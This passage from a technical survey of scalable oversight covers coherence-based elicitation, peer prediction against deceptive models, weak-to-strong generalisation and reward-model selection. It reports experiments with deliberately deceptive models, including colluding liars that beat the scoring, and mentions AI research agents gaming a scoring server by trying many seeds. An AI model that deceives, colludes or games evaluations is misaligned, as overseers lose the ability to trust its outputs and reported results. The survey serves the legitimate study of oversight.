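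A further theorem shows that a particular worst-case guarantee on accuracy is strongest when the model that measures description length is as close as possible to the process that generated the true answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues take this as a reason to use a pretrained model. They acknowledge that the method with the best guarantee may not work best in practice, and that they ran no comparison with other kinds of regularisation. The explanation for why maximising coherence should work without any separate labels remains a conjecture.

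They also answer the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. They argue that pretraining has exposed the model to so much true information that most coherent falsehoods have long descriptions. They require the truth to be more coherent than the average set of answers the model would give. But the search picks the most coherent set, so even if the truth meets that requirement, a falsehood that fits the model's predictions better would still be chosen. The most likely example is a misconception that is common in the training text.

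In one of their experiments, coherence improved but the answers did not. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific and four emotional questions and had it repeatedly regenerate each answer in light of the others. The scientific answers drifted into the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis began "A sacred invitation". They describe the example as lightly cherry-picked. In another experiment, a small Llama model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires labels.

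### From the Bayesian truth serum to language models

Peer prediction comes from economics, where the problem is how to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) asks each person for an answer and a forecast of what share of others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people forecast. If 30% say yes and the typical forecast was 20%, a "yes" scores ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41. The reasoning is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so a sincere answer is likely to be more common than the group forecast. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, doesn't ask people for forecasts. It uses one person's report to update a prediction of another person's report, then pays the first person according to how good the prediction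 was.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Each round has three roles:

- The **source** is the model under evaluation.
- The **target** is another model that has answered the same question.
- The **expert** is a third model, possibly much weaker, that estimates how likely the target's answer is.

The source's score is

log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer)

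Suppose the expert assigns the target's answer a probability of 0.25 without the source's answer and 0.5 with it. The source then scores ln(0.5/0.25) = +0.69. If the probability instead fell to 0.2, the source would score ln(0.2/0.25) = −0.22. Every model serves as both source and target, and its final score is the average of its scores as source.

The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with answers by "Alice" (the source) and "Bob" (the target), followed by a new question with only Alice's answer. The researchers record the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer and reasoning, then repeat the procedure without Alice's answers.

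### Two theorems about honesty

The first theorem extends a known result about three people to any number of participants and experts. It assumes that:

- each participant has a private answer that nobody else sees;
- all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning that they agree on how likely every combination of private answers is;
- all of them want to maximise their expected scores, with experts earning more for accurate probabilities.

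Under these assumptions, honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff for anyone. The proof works because altering an answer can destroy information about the target's answer but cannot add any.

Models trained on different data will not share a prior, so the second theorem relaxes that assumption. The priors of participants and experts can differ, but they must be independent draws from the same distribution. Two constants limit how much they vary. *I*₀ limits how strongly any prior links one participant's answer to another's, and *L*₀ limits how far two priors can differ on the probability of a single answer. The scoring rule also changes slightly, averaging the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Then, with probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε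 by lying alone, provided that the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε) × log((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ)

where |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. This guarantee holds before anyone sees a private answer, and it assumes that participants know the distribution of priors and the experts' actual priors. An extension lets participants hold different beliefs about the distribution.

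The theorem requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts when there are four possible answers, *I*₀ + *L*₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, the requirement rises to about 1.6 million of each. The proof in the appendix has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise these figures further. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not cover it. Smaller pools may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

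### What the theorems leave open

Honesty here means reporting one's private answer, which can be wrong. Participants who share a misconception can report it honestly, and each one's report can help predict the others'.

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If all participants always answer "yes", the expert is certain of every answer in advance and all scores are zero. No participant can improve on this alone, though all would score higher if everyone were honest. If all participants swap "yes" and "no", and the expert knows it, their answers are as informative as honest ones and receive the same scores. The theorem gives no reason to expect models trained on the score to reach the honest equilibrium rather than the swapped one.

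For a developer choosing among overseers, there is a more basic gap. The theorem compares what one participant earns by lying with what the same participant would earn by being honest. It does not show that honest participants outscore dishonest ones. With two participants, it in fact implies a tie. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(target | source) / *P*(target) = *P*(source | target) / *P*(source)

so if the source's answer doubles the probability of the target's, the target's answer also doubles the probability of the source's. An expert with consistent probabilities would give the two models the same score on every question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen argue that a well-informed source can help to predict a less informed target but not the other way round. That asymmetry can appear only if the expert's probabilities break Bayes' rule, as a language model's may well do. The success of peer prediction with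 two participants is therefore an experimental finding that their theorems do not explain.

With three or more participants, even an ideal expert can give different scores, but shared errors distort them. Take the three judges from the discussion of agreement, and an expert who knows how often each pair agrees:

| Average peer-prediction score | Judge 1 (90%) | Judge 2 (80%) | Judge 3 (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
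| All errors independent | **0.09** | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Judges 2 and 3 share errors | 0.09 | **0.14** | 0.11 |

The shared errors again put the best judge last, so for yes-or-no verdicts, prediction still needs independent errors, just as agreement does. Peer prediction is more useful for long answers, where the reasoning can contain information that the verdict alone does not.

### Experiments on deception

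Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters. In the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and used a 135-million-parameter expert to score the answers. Training the damaged model to prefer higher-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using the verdicts of a conventional judge with 7 billion parameters. However, the three honest copies always outnumbered the deceptive one.

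Other experiments tested whether scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones from the same model. Conventional judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out the target's answer alone, so the source makes little difference. If the expert already gives that answer a probability of 0.9, even a perfect source can score only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. At 0.25, a perfect source can score ln(1/0.25) ≈ 1.39, so the scores of honest and deceptive sources can differ more. The trend is not smooth, though. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter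 expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert.

Two further tests in the appendix address whether the method simply rewards similarity to an honest majority. Qiu, Carroll and Allen repeated the original test with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and again with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. Weak experts still did better in both.

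Collusion is harder to dismiss, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen acknowledge that their theorems do not cover it. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured deception once two of the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant generally scored higher by being honest than by lying, even when three of the four were deceptive, but honest participants did not reliably outscore the liars.

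### From honesty to accuracy

Qiu, Carroll and Allen compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters to test whether peer prediction recognises good answers as well as honest ones. Larger models tended to score higher across the 85 domains. Qiu and colleagues treat size as a proxy for the quality of reasoning, but larger models may also differ in style and length, and those differences could help an expert to predict text.

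Comparisons with actual accuracy are less encouraging. Averaged by domain, scores had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The appendix also reports correlations with the correctness of individual answers, from participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
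|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.19** | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Conventional judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | **0.24** |

Qiu, Carroll and Allen attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. This mismatch can explain only part of the shortfall. If scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would still be 0.80. The mismatch also does not explain the negative values. With the largest expert, a developer who kept the highest-scoring answers would tend to keep wrong ones.

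The choice of expert can therefore reverse the result, and which expert to trust cannot be determined from the scores. Qiu, Carroll and Allen recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that performs best.

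## Choosing weak supervisors and strong students

A developer can also produce a new overseer by training a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels. This means choosing a supervisor, a student and a point at which to stop training, usually without correct labels for the task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment that most research on these choices still uses. Small models supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

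1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new items, and fine-tune a large model on its labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

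PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen-14B, to mark answers to science questions. They tried two supervisors:

| Accuracy | GPT-2 as supervisor | Qwen-1.8B as supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 83.8% |
| Student | 77.9% | **88.1%** |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 93.4% |
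| PGR | **46%** | 45% |

With GPT-2, the student gains 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, a PGR of 46%. PGR is slightly higher with GPT-2, although its student is ten points less accurate. PGR ranks students of the same supervisor correctly if they have the same ceiling, but it is a poor way to choose a supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. PGR was only about 10% in reward modelling, where the student predicts which chatbot response people prefer. They also tried a confidence loss, which trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and its own current prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

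These results may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour prominently, which could make human mistakes easier to copy than those of a small model. Later research has kept the basic experiment but added theories about which errors a student copies and methods for ignoring some of the weak labels.

### When to stop training

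With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly just copies its supervisor. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about newer methods that train a student to match a weak model's word probabilities. The weak model itself, or a target derived from it, best satisfies the objective of these methods.

Students can therefore be most accurate partway through training. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues measured how much PGR would improve if a developer could keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on correct labels:

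| Tasks | Compared with | Improvement in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stopping on weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps | Stopping on weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps, confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | 5 points |
| Reward modelling | End of training | 5 points |

The comparisons with stopping on weak labels measure that criterion's regret in points of PGR. For the GPT-2 supervisor above, ten points of PGR would be about three points of accuracy. The improvements may be slightly overstated, because noise in the test scores inflates the highest score among many checkpoints.

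Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, explain how training can undo a student's progress. In their model, items contain easy clues, hard clues or both. The supervisor learns only the easy clues and guesses when an item has only hard ones. Its labels are usually correct on items with both kinds, so the student can learn the hard clues from those items.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, an early checkpoint gives the true answer on every training item, including those the supervisor mislabelled. In their simulations with 20,000 items, further training fitted the wrong labels and accuracy fell. With 2,000 items, the student ended training more accurate than its supervisor, and with 75 it never improved much on the supervisor's 85% accuracy. The best time to stop therefore depends on the amount of data. Label Wave, the label-free stopping rule from Yuan and colleagues,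 might help find it.

### Agreement with the supervisor

A student that answers every question correctly agrees with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor is right. Choosing the student that agrees most would therefore favour one that copies mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no questions. The student repeats a share *r* of its correct verdicts and a share *e* of its wrong ones. Then

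agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*e*

accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

Three made-up students of a supervisor that is 70% accurate show how little agreement reveals:

| | Correct verdicts repeated | Wrong verdicts repeated | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student J | 100% | 100% | **100%** | 70% |
| Student K | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | **84.5%** |
| Student L | 80% | 75% | 78.5% | 63.5% |

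Choosing the model that agrees least with the supervisor would not help either, since K and L agree with the supervisor equally often but differ in accuracy by 21 points.

Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with their supervisor at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they must have repeated some of its mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which by the equations above means the student repeated fewer than half of the mistakes.

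### When disagreement measures improvement

Under some conditions, a student's disagreement with the weak labels shows how much it has improved on them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for numerical predictions. Let *f* be the correct answers, *w* the supervisor's and *s* the student's, and write ‖*w* − *f*‖² for the average squared difference between *w* and *f*. The misfit is ‖*w* − *s*‖². The theorem requires three conditions:

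- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, so any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if the developer trains only a final linear layer.
- The correct answers *f* are in that set.
- Training finds the *s* in the set that is closest to *w*.

The proof compares *s* with points on the line from *s* to *f*. Write ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ for the average product of *x* and *y*.

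1. For any *t* between 0 and 1, the point *s* + *t*(*f* − *s*) is in the set, because the set is convex.
2. That point cannot be closer to *w* than *s* is. Expanding the squared distance gives −2*t*⟨*w* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩ + *t*²‖*f* − *s*‖² ≥ 0.
3. Dividing by *t* and letting *t* shrink to zero gives ⟨*w* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩ ≤ 0.
4. The supervisor's error is ‖*w* − *f*‖² = ‖*w* − *s*‖² + ‖*s* − *f*‖² − 2⟨*w* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩. The last term cannot reduce the total, so

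‖*s* − *f*‖² ≤ ‖*w* − *f*‖² − ‖*w* − *s*‖²

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

For example, suppose the correct answers to two questions are 3 and 0, and the supervisor answers 5 and 4. Its total squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. Student M can learn any answer to question 1 but always answers 0 to question 2, so it learns 5 and 0. Its misfit is 16 and its error is 4, so its error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly its misfit. Student N always answers 0 to question 1 but can learn any answer to question 2, so it learns 0 and 4. Its misfit and error are both 25, and both are larger than M's. N breaks the second condition because it cannot represent the correct answer to question 1.

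A developer can therefore use misfit to compare students of one supervisor only if all of them can at least approximately represent the correct answers. Even then, misfit generally ranks the students by their guaranteed improvement over the supervisor, which may differ from the order of their actual errors. If the students can learn any linear combination of their features, the improvement equals the misfit, so misfit ranks their actual errors exactly.

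The developer also has to measure misfit on new inputs. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example in which the student reproduces the weak labels almost perfectly during training, so its training misfit is close to zero. But on new data, its error is 0.16, compared with 0.40 for the supervisor.

Charikar and colleagues also ran simulations in which they swapped the models' roles, so that the supervisor had the better representation of the data. Misfit then measured how much worse the student was than the supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when they reduced the pretraining data, because a deep network then learned a poorer representation than a shallow one. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student is much better or much worse than its supervisor, and model size does not reliably show which.

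Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing among supervisors by subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and keeping the student with the lowest difference. On one chemistry data set, this method selected the best of eight students. But measuring a supervisor's error requires correct labels, and the chosen supervisor was also the largest, so a developer might have picked it anyway.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification. It measures misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and can change when they are swapped. The guarantee requires training to minimise the divergence with the distributions in the opposite order from usual, so it does not cover ordinary fine-tuning.

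### The errors that a student absorbs

Li and Cai study which of several supervisors a student should learn from. In their simplest case, each supervisor's squared error splits into a part that the student can represent, and so absorbs, and a part that it filters out:

supervisor's error = absorbed error + filtered error

student's error = *A* + absorbed error

Here *A* is the error the student would have even if it learned from correct labels. Suppose *A* is 1. One supervisor has an absorbed error of 4 and a filtered error of 1, so its total error is 5 and its student's error is 1 + 4 = 5. Another has an absorbed error of 1 and a filtered error of 9, so its total error is 10, but its student's error is 1 + 1 = 2. The second supervisor is less accurate but trains the better student, because the student filters out most of the supervisor's mistakes.

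Choosing the supervisor whose student improves on it most would also be a mistake. That improvement is the filtered error minus *A*, so it can be large because the supervisor is very inaccurate. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, supervisors' accuracy and their value as teachers had a rank correlation of 0.34 when errors had strong structure, compared with 0.70 when errors were spread evenly. They leave open how often accuracy and teaching value diverge in practice.

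Unlabelled data cannot show how much of a supervisor's error a student learns. Li and Cai prove this with two possible worlds, built from three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*.

- Supervisor 1 answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so its student learns 2*u* + *z*.
- Supervisor 2 answers −2*u* + *z* − *v*, so its student learns −2*u* + *z*.
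- The correct answer is ½*u* + *v* in World 1 and −½*u* − *v* in World 2.

Both worlds have the same inputs, supervisors' answers and students' answers. An answer's squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients that remain after subtracting the correct answer. For supervisor 1's student in World 1, subtracting the correct answer leaves 1.5*u* + *z* − *v*, so the squared error is 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25.

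| Squared error | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | **4.25** | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | **4.25** |

Supervisor 1 has the better student in World 1, and supervisor 2 has the better student in World 2. Whether to train a student also depends on the world. Training on supervisor 1's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in World 1 but lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in World 2.

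Mixing the supervisors' labels works better than choosing one supervisor. The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in World 1 and 3/8 in World 2, for an error of 2 in each. A developer who cannot tell which world they are in can weight the supervisors equally, which gives an error of 2.25 in both. This is a regret of 0.25 relative to the best mixture, and no method without correct labels can guarantee a smaller expected regret.

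### How many correct labels settle the choice

A few correct labels, which Li and Cai call anchors, can settle the choice. In the example, the error of supervisor 1's student minus that of supervisor 2's student is

−8 × (average of the correct answer times *u*)

The developer therefore needs to estimate only one number, which is ½ in World 1 and −½ in World 2. The developer can multiply each correct label by *u*, average the results and choose supervisor 1 if the average is positive. With ten randomly chosen labels, this selects the better student about 95% of the time. A developer who knew that these were the only two possible worlds would need just one label.

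With *m* supervisors, the choice of weights depends on at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student has. Li and Cai prove that *n* labels are enough to bring the expected regret, in squared error, down to at most

*v*²(*m* − 1) / *n*

where *v*² here is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. If the labels are +1 and −1, *v*² is 1, so five supervisors and 100 labels give an expected regret of at most 0.04. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

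Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce the number of unknowns. Assuming that their errors are suitably independent can too, but a developer cannot check that assumption without labels. Labels for a random sample of inputs may also miss rare kinds of input.

Whether each student will beat its supervisor is a separate question. In simulations with random labels, Li and Cai needed 100 to 110 labels to answer it reliably when the comparisons were duplicates, even with 256 comparisons. When the comparisons were independent, they needed 175 labels for two comparisons and 749 for 256.

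These results assume a linear learner, meaning that training on a mixture of two supervisors' labels produces the same mixture of their two students. Linear classifiers trained on frozen activations with squared loss satisfy this assumption, even with some forms of regularisation and early stopping. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model satisfies it at best approximately, and procedures that adjust the stopping time or other settings to each supervisor's labels do not satisfy it. All the experiments use synthetic data, so the label counts are not a reliable guide for language-model overseers.

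### Matching supervisors to students

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposes a way to rank supervisors without labels. The method uses the supervisor's and student's activations on unlabelled inputs to estimate how much the student can learn that the supervisor cannot. A supervisor trained on correct labels will make mistakes on what it cannot learn, and the student can copy those mistakes. A lower estimate therefore suggests a better supervisor.

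This measure correlated strongly with the students' errors in three experiments, which used 150 small chemistry models, 22 text-embedding models and 28 small language models as supervisors. In the chemistry experiment, it distinguished between supervisors more finely than model size did.

This does not contradict Li and Cai, because the measure assumes that supervisors learned from correct labels and that their activations show what they failed to learn. It therefore offers no guarantee for a judge that a developer has only prompted. There was also some indirect use of labels. For fully fine-tuned language models, last-layer activations gave worse results than activations from many layers, and finding this out required measuring the students' errors.

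Goel and colleagues tested whether students learn more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and compared each student's accuracy before and after training. Students improved more when their mistakes were less similar to their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so complementary knowledge seems to matter, but much less than the uncontrolled correlation suggests.

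They also compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels. Where the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, presumably because of its own prior knowledge. Where the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which suggests it learned something from the supervisor that the copy lacked. Some of this could be chance, since another copy trained on correct labels would probably make slightly different mistakes.

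Goel and colleagues measured similarity with CAPA, which requires correct answers, so a developer without labels cannot use it to match supervisors to students.

### Deciding which weak labels to trust

A developer can use only some of a supervisor's labels instead of accepting or rejecting the supervisor as a whole. Lang and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the student can already answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 80%, they use the student's answer as the label. Otherwise they use the weak supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

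With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this raised PGR from 45% to 71% on science questions and from 18% to 41% on the reading questions in BoolQ. But changing only the loss function did almost as well on BoolQ, with 83.3% accuracy compared with 83.4%. The classifier needs correct labels, but they can come from other data sets.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, predict whether the supervisor is right instead. They train a small network on the supervisor's activations, using labelled multiple-choice questions from one data set. They then apply it to other multiple-choice data sets and keep only the weak labels with the highest scores. In one test, a one-billion-parameter supervisor with an accuracy of 43.1% labelled questions for a student with 13 billion parameters:

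| Student's training labels | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Random selection of weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7% | 39% | 88% |
| Most trusted weak labels | **80.9%** | **96%** | **99%** |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report recovery, which measures progress from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's. The PGR column applies the usual formula to their accuracies. The untrained student already has a PGR of 81%, so a high PGR does not necessarily mean that the student learned much from the weak labels.

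Selecting labels by agreement between two supervisors helped this student, but it worked worse than random selection for three larger students from another model family. The trust scores did better than both methods for all four students. They became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so a developer needs labelled data in a similar format.

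In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents search for better training methods. On chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, while two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains a contrast-consistent search probe on the student's activations and gives little weight to examples where the probe disagrees with the weak label. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how the student groups them.

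Neither method uses correct labels to train the student. But the agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive the PGR, which the server calculated from correct labels. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. The methods therefore differ in where correct labels enter, apart from any used to train the supervisor:

| Method | Correct labels needed |
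|---|---|
| Confidence loss | None to train the student, though Burns and colleagues used them while developing the method |
| Classifier for what the student knows | From other data sets |
| Trust scores from the supervisor's activations | From another data set in a similar format |
| The AI agents' methods | None to train the student, but many rounds of feedback from labelled test data |

This kind of feedback can favour a method that works only on the data used for the search. The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding, but another that Wen and colleagues tested worked on maths and failed on coding. When they tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

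## Choosing reward models that will be optimised against

Developers use a reward model's scores to pick the best of several responses or to train another model, called the policy. Both uses favour responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of responses perfectly but rates the other 1% far too high. It would look excellent on a random sample. But if a developer draws 16 responses to a prompt and keeps the top scorer, the chance of keeping an overrated one is 15%, and with 256 responses it is 92%. A reward model that often misranks nearly equal responses would have lower average accuracy but could do much less harm. Selection regret counts only accuracy, so it understates the harm a bad choice can do.

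### Where labelled benchmarks stop helping

This difficulty remains even when correct labels are available. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, and compared reward models' scores on it with their results in use. In one comparison, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. Scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of those picks.

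The benchmark was much less useful for training. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than that. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, even though the mismatched models (versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct) share a base model with it. They also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues advise developers to repeat a top reward model's recipe in their own set-up instead of downloading the finished model.

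Choosing the base model for a reward model raises a similar problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compared 40 base models and found that replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best one of similar size raised the reward model's score by 3% to 14%. Many ordinary benchmarks correlated with that score at 0.8 or higher, but they were poor at identifying the top few models, the ones a developer wants.

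### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures this spread. For a given prompt, it is the average of (score − mean score)² over the responses the policy is likely to give. If two responses are equally likely, a reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001, and one that ranks them the same way but scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16.

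Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely when they score above the average for their prompt, so it changes the policy very little when all the scores are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain in reward is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3. All else equal, this lower limit is about 12 times higher for the first reward model than for the second. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one that scores one good response far above the rest.

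They tested this with six reward models and a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. One of the six ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores into a narrow range, and it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on benchmark responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the compressed model.

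A developer can measure the variance of a reward model's scores without labels by scoring a sample of the policy's responses. Before comparing candidates, the developer must put their scores on a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. The developer must also repeat the measurement for each policy, since a reward model can separate one policy's likely responses but not another's.

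Variance doesn't show whether a reward model gives higher scores to better responses. Reversing the sign of every score leaves the variance unchanged, but training would then make the policy worse. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training. The true reward did not rise to match, because the model was inaccurate. A developer who chose by variance would have kept it, even though it had the lowest benchmark score of the four. Variance is better suited to rejecting reward models that would make training too slow. It is irrelevant to picking the best of several responses, because only the ranking matters there.

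### Invariance to rewording

A reward model should not change its ranking of two responses because someone paraphrases them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the original RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and renamed variables in code. Leading reward models became less accurate and did worse than chance on some edits. In the benchmark's maths questions, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score came from recognising the format.

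Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, which requires labels, but a developer without them can count how often an edit reverses a ranking. As with a judge's contradictions, each reversal reveals a mistake, but a reward model with no reversals may still be flawed, since a preference for longer responses would survive most of these edits.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores:

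| Accuracy | Hard chat questions, original | Hard chat questions, edited | Safety, original | Safety, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | **70.6%** | 54.1% | **84.6%** | **75.3%** |
| Trained on paraphrases | 66.4% | **57.7%** | 78.9% | 73.1% |

The second model lost less accuracy to the edits in both categories. But on safety it was less accurate both before and after them, so choosing the more invariant model would have meant choosing the worse one. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to align a language model, though, outputs obtained with the second won up to 59% of comparisons. This training reduces the kind of error that a search for high scores would exploit, which may be why invariance helped even where accuracy fell.

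### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several reward models, average their scores, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the average may be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how well disagreement predicts error. They fine-tuned an ensemble from copies of one pretrained model and measured error against a reward model trained on far more human data. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. When they used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on a random selection. They suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained model.

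In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. On a labelled test of summaries, the 25 medium-sized reward models had similar accuracy, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But they were not interchangeable, because when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

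Disagreement among the reward models increased during reinforcement learning, especially when a weak penalty let the policy move far from its starting point. Such a rise is a useful sign that the scores are becoming unreliable, but it does not show which reward model to trust.

Averaging reward models helped when they differed enough. With the largest reward models, summaries picked by an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds beat the unaligned policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. A still larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have made some of the same mistakes.

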